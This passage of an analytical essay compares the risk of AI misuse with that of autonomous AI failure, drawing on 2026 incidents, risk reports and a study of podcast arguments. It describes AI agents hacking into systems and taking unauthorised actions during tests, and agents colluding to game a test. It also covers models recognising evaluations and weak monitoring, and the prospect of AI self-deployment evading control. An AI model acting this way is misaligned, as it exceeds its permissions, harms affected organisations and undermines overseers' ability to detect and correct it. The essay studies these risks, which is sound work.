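Other failures went unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the break-in that its first search missed happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. Failures in safeguards against misuse can also go unnoticed. A commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse.

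Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most of these failures occurred in tests, which exist to reveal faults before anyone relies on a system. But their argument assumes that an AI system gains power only when people decide to trust it. The agents in the July attack gained administrative control of computers by exploiting them, although no organisation had decided that the agents were ready for that control.

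### Harm without a wicked person

People who put autonomous failure first begin by arguing that it requires less than misuse does. Misuse needs someone who wants to do harm, has access to a suitable system and knows how to use it. Nearly all users are honest, but a system can fail while they are using it normally. If people run a system billions of times, even a rare fault can cause many failures.

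Deterrence also works differently for AI agents. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster, but it has no effect on an AI agent. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but only if they detect it.

Deterrence doesn't work on every human attacker, since some terrorists expect to die. The law can still deter the company that built the agent, as the lawsuits against OpenAI are partly meant to do. But if a company worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of liability would give its owners too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

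Another argument for putting failure first is that many safeguards against misuse depend on developers being able to control how their systems behave. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to help with weapons. If training doesn't reliably control what the model does, the developer can't rely on those refusals. Work on misalignment would also support the defences against misuse.

However, misuse can also undo alignment. Someone who steals a well-behaved model, or downloads an openly released one, can retrain it to pursue destructive goals. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of machine learning, wrote in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* that a dangerous autonomous system could come from goals that nobody intended, or from a person who deliberately set it loose. In his view, solving misalignment would not be enough while a single person could still misuse such a system.

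Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, permanently controlling a superintelligent machine would be like building a "perpetual safety machine". The software would have to be the most complex ever written and remain free of bugs for a century or more, while the system modified itself and interacted with malicious people. People can try again after an ordinary security failure, but not after human extinction.

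Even a small yearly risk can add up. If the chance of an irrecoverable failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 100 years is about 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is still nearly 10%. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but that is also true of dams. It matters more whether the yearly risk falls quickly enough, and we can't tell that from his argument.

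### Ngo's case against ranking them

In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo, a researcher then known for his work at OpenAI, proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He said that people will increasingly misuse AI agents by giving them a harmful task and letting them work alone. From then on, such an agent's behaviour may look the same as that of a misaligned agent that chose the task itself. The cases differ only in where the task came from, and Ngo doubts that this should decide how we classify threats.

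He argued that researchers working on the two dangers face many of the same technical problems:

| Problem in preventing misalignment | Similar problem in preventing misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what AI systems do | Monitoring what users do with them |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until conditions change | Detecting a hidden trigger that someone planted in a model |
| Stopping one AI system from sending another a message that makes it misbehave | Stopping a person from doing the same with a cleverly worded request |

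The political problems depend more on who is involved than on whether a person or a machine is in charge. Suppose a government wants to stop AI from being misused to design bioweapons. If it fears terrorists, it may want to keep powerful models out of public hands. But if it fears hostile states, which will have such models anyway, it may want to release models openly so that more people can work on defence. Similarly, a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that runs throughout a major army.

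Ngo therefore suggested thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. The people in such a group might control the AI systems, or the reverse, and outsiders might not know which. He hoped this framing would also prevent a political split between those who fear small groups with powerful AI and those who fear governments or large companies with it.

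The Hugging Face attack gives his argument some support. For four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not know that its own test was responsible. The defenders had to find the intruder and close the routes it had used, whoever had sent it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hugging Face used an openly available AI model to work out what had happened, which fits Ngo's point that open models can help with defence.

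But his proposal covers only part of autonomous failure. An agent that deletes a database by mistake isn't trying to seize power, and neither is a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board worked together, but mostly to score well on a test.

The first step also matters more for prevention than Ngo allows. A developer can stop some misuse by refusing requests or closing accounts, but these measures don't help when the user is honest. The police can arrest the human members of a coalition and question them about the others. So the distinction is most useful before an attack and when investigating its cause, and less useful while defenders are trying to stop it.

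### Where podcast guests disagree

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out where such arguments begin to diverge. They analysed 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, technologists and other public figures, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently picked out each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk.

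The researchers sorted the premises into factual claims about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims that one thing leads to another, evaluative claims about what is good or bad, and definitional claims about what a word means. They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

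For each contradiction, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5% | about 4% |

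About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. Facts were the most common kind of premise but a much less common source of conflict. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a bad one.

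The pessimists' most common argument, made in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The optimists' most common argument, made in 10 chains from 10 speakers, was that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Six more chains relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. The study also includes the argument that the danger comes from human misuse, not from AI acting autonomously.

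However, the study compares optimists with pessimists rather than people who put misuse first with people who put failure first. Someone who fears AI-assisted bioweapons could be a pessimist about existential risk and still agree with LeCun about drives. Fridman also chose the guests, so the number of speakers who made an argument doesn't show how widely experts accept it.

Human checks give the method some support. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, which shows that the models usually summarised the arguments faithfully, though they may not always have identified the real source of a disagreement. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. It also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and it produced little agreement.

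If these disagreements are mostly about causes and forecasts, new evidence should be able to narrow them. The incidents and assessments of 2026 provide some of that evidence.

### Do failures grow with ability?

The argument for putting autonomous failure first is much stronger if failures become more dangerous as AI systems improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and because severe misalignment affecting all of their behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. This was still higher than the company's previous rating of "very low".

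Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

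The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. If the risk is low mainly because the model's abilities are limited, that reason weakens with each more capable model. Evidence that the model was well aligned would have been more reassuring about its successors.

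In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities that help with AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

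More capable models do not necessarily misbehave more often. In its tests, AISI found no clear tendency for them to cheat more. In Anthropic's simulation of an earlier break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors did so about 30% of the time. But if each harmful action by a successor did more than about 2.7 times as much damage as one by Mythos 5, the average damage across all runs would still rise. Nobody yet knows how quickly the damage per failure is growing.

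The nature of the misbehaviour matters too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of it to a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training", and doubts that it reflects coherent goals or deliberate sabotage. That may explain why the failures have been limited so far. The post still predicts that this kind of misalignment will end in catastrophe if nobody solves it.

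Researchers may also misjudge the trend because models sometimes recognise a test. METR (2026) raised this worry in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that training may only teach models to do well on published alignment tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly start improving themselves much faster.

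However, the skill that makes a misaligned agent dangerous also makes it more useful to a criminal. Evidence of greater ability is therefore a reason to put failure first only if failures become dangerous faster than misuse does, or if developers are better at preventing misuse than preventing failures.

### Can people recover from a failure?

If people can always recover from a failure, they can learn from it and prevent the next one, as LeCun and the two Princeton researchers expect. So far, people have mostly recovered. Jason Lemkin got his database back, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Stolen information can't be taken back, but nothing in the public record of the agent incidents suggests that people permanently lost control of an AI system.

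The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten, usefully distinguishes an AI system that merely misbehaves from one that escapes its servers and acts to evade human control. The known cases of 2026 are of the first kind. In its June progress report, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

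That conclusion is reassuring as long as somebody investigates, but nobody noticed the January break-in by Anthropic's model for about seven months. An AI system that could hide for that long and wanted to spread would be much harder to remove. (A system that only wanted to finish its test would probably have stopped by then.)

Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It considers its precautions likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular circumstances. If a model had severe misalignment throughout its behaviour and nobody had noticed, Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so.

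Misuse can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a contagious virus once a terrorist has released it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prioritise any danger that could kill millions of people, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Do attackers or errors reach catastrophic scale first?

Misuse seems to need less from the AI system. A person who wants to cause a disaster can supply the motive, the money and the physical work, so the system only has to help with the parts that the person can't do. For a comparable disaster without a malicious person, the system has to do nearly everything itself. This suggests that, as AI improves, it will be able to help someone cause a disaster before it can cause one on its own.

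The argument is most convincing for biology, where someone has to obtain materials and work with them in a laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that tests of how much its models could help with biological weapons had produced concerning results, and that the company had detected and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for such weapons (reply quoted in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Those attempts might have failed anyway, and a company has an interest in describing its safeguards as necessary. But the attempts suggest that some people already have the motive, so the remaining obstacles are their lack of skill and the developers' precautions.

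Hacking is different because an AI agent can do all the work itself. In tests by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden string from a simulated network. They had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its products, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would act this way.

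Developers also use their most capable models before anyone else can. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so an outside criminal would have had to steal it. The model was already running inside OpenAI's network, without many of its usual safeguards, on a task that rewarded hacking. Under those conditions, an autonomous failure can cause harm that attackers can't yet cause.

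This advantage may last only until the developer releases the model or a rival produces an equally good one. Attackers can then try to use the same abilities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave the two dangers similar chances of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but they had not yet seen a developer's own agents break into another company.
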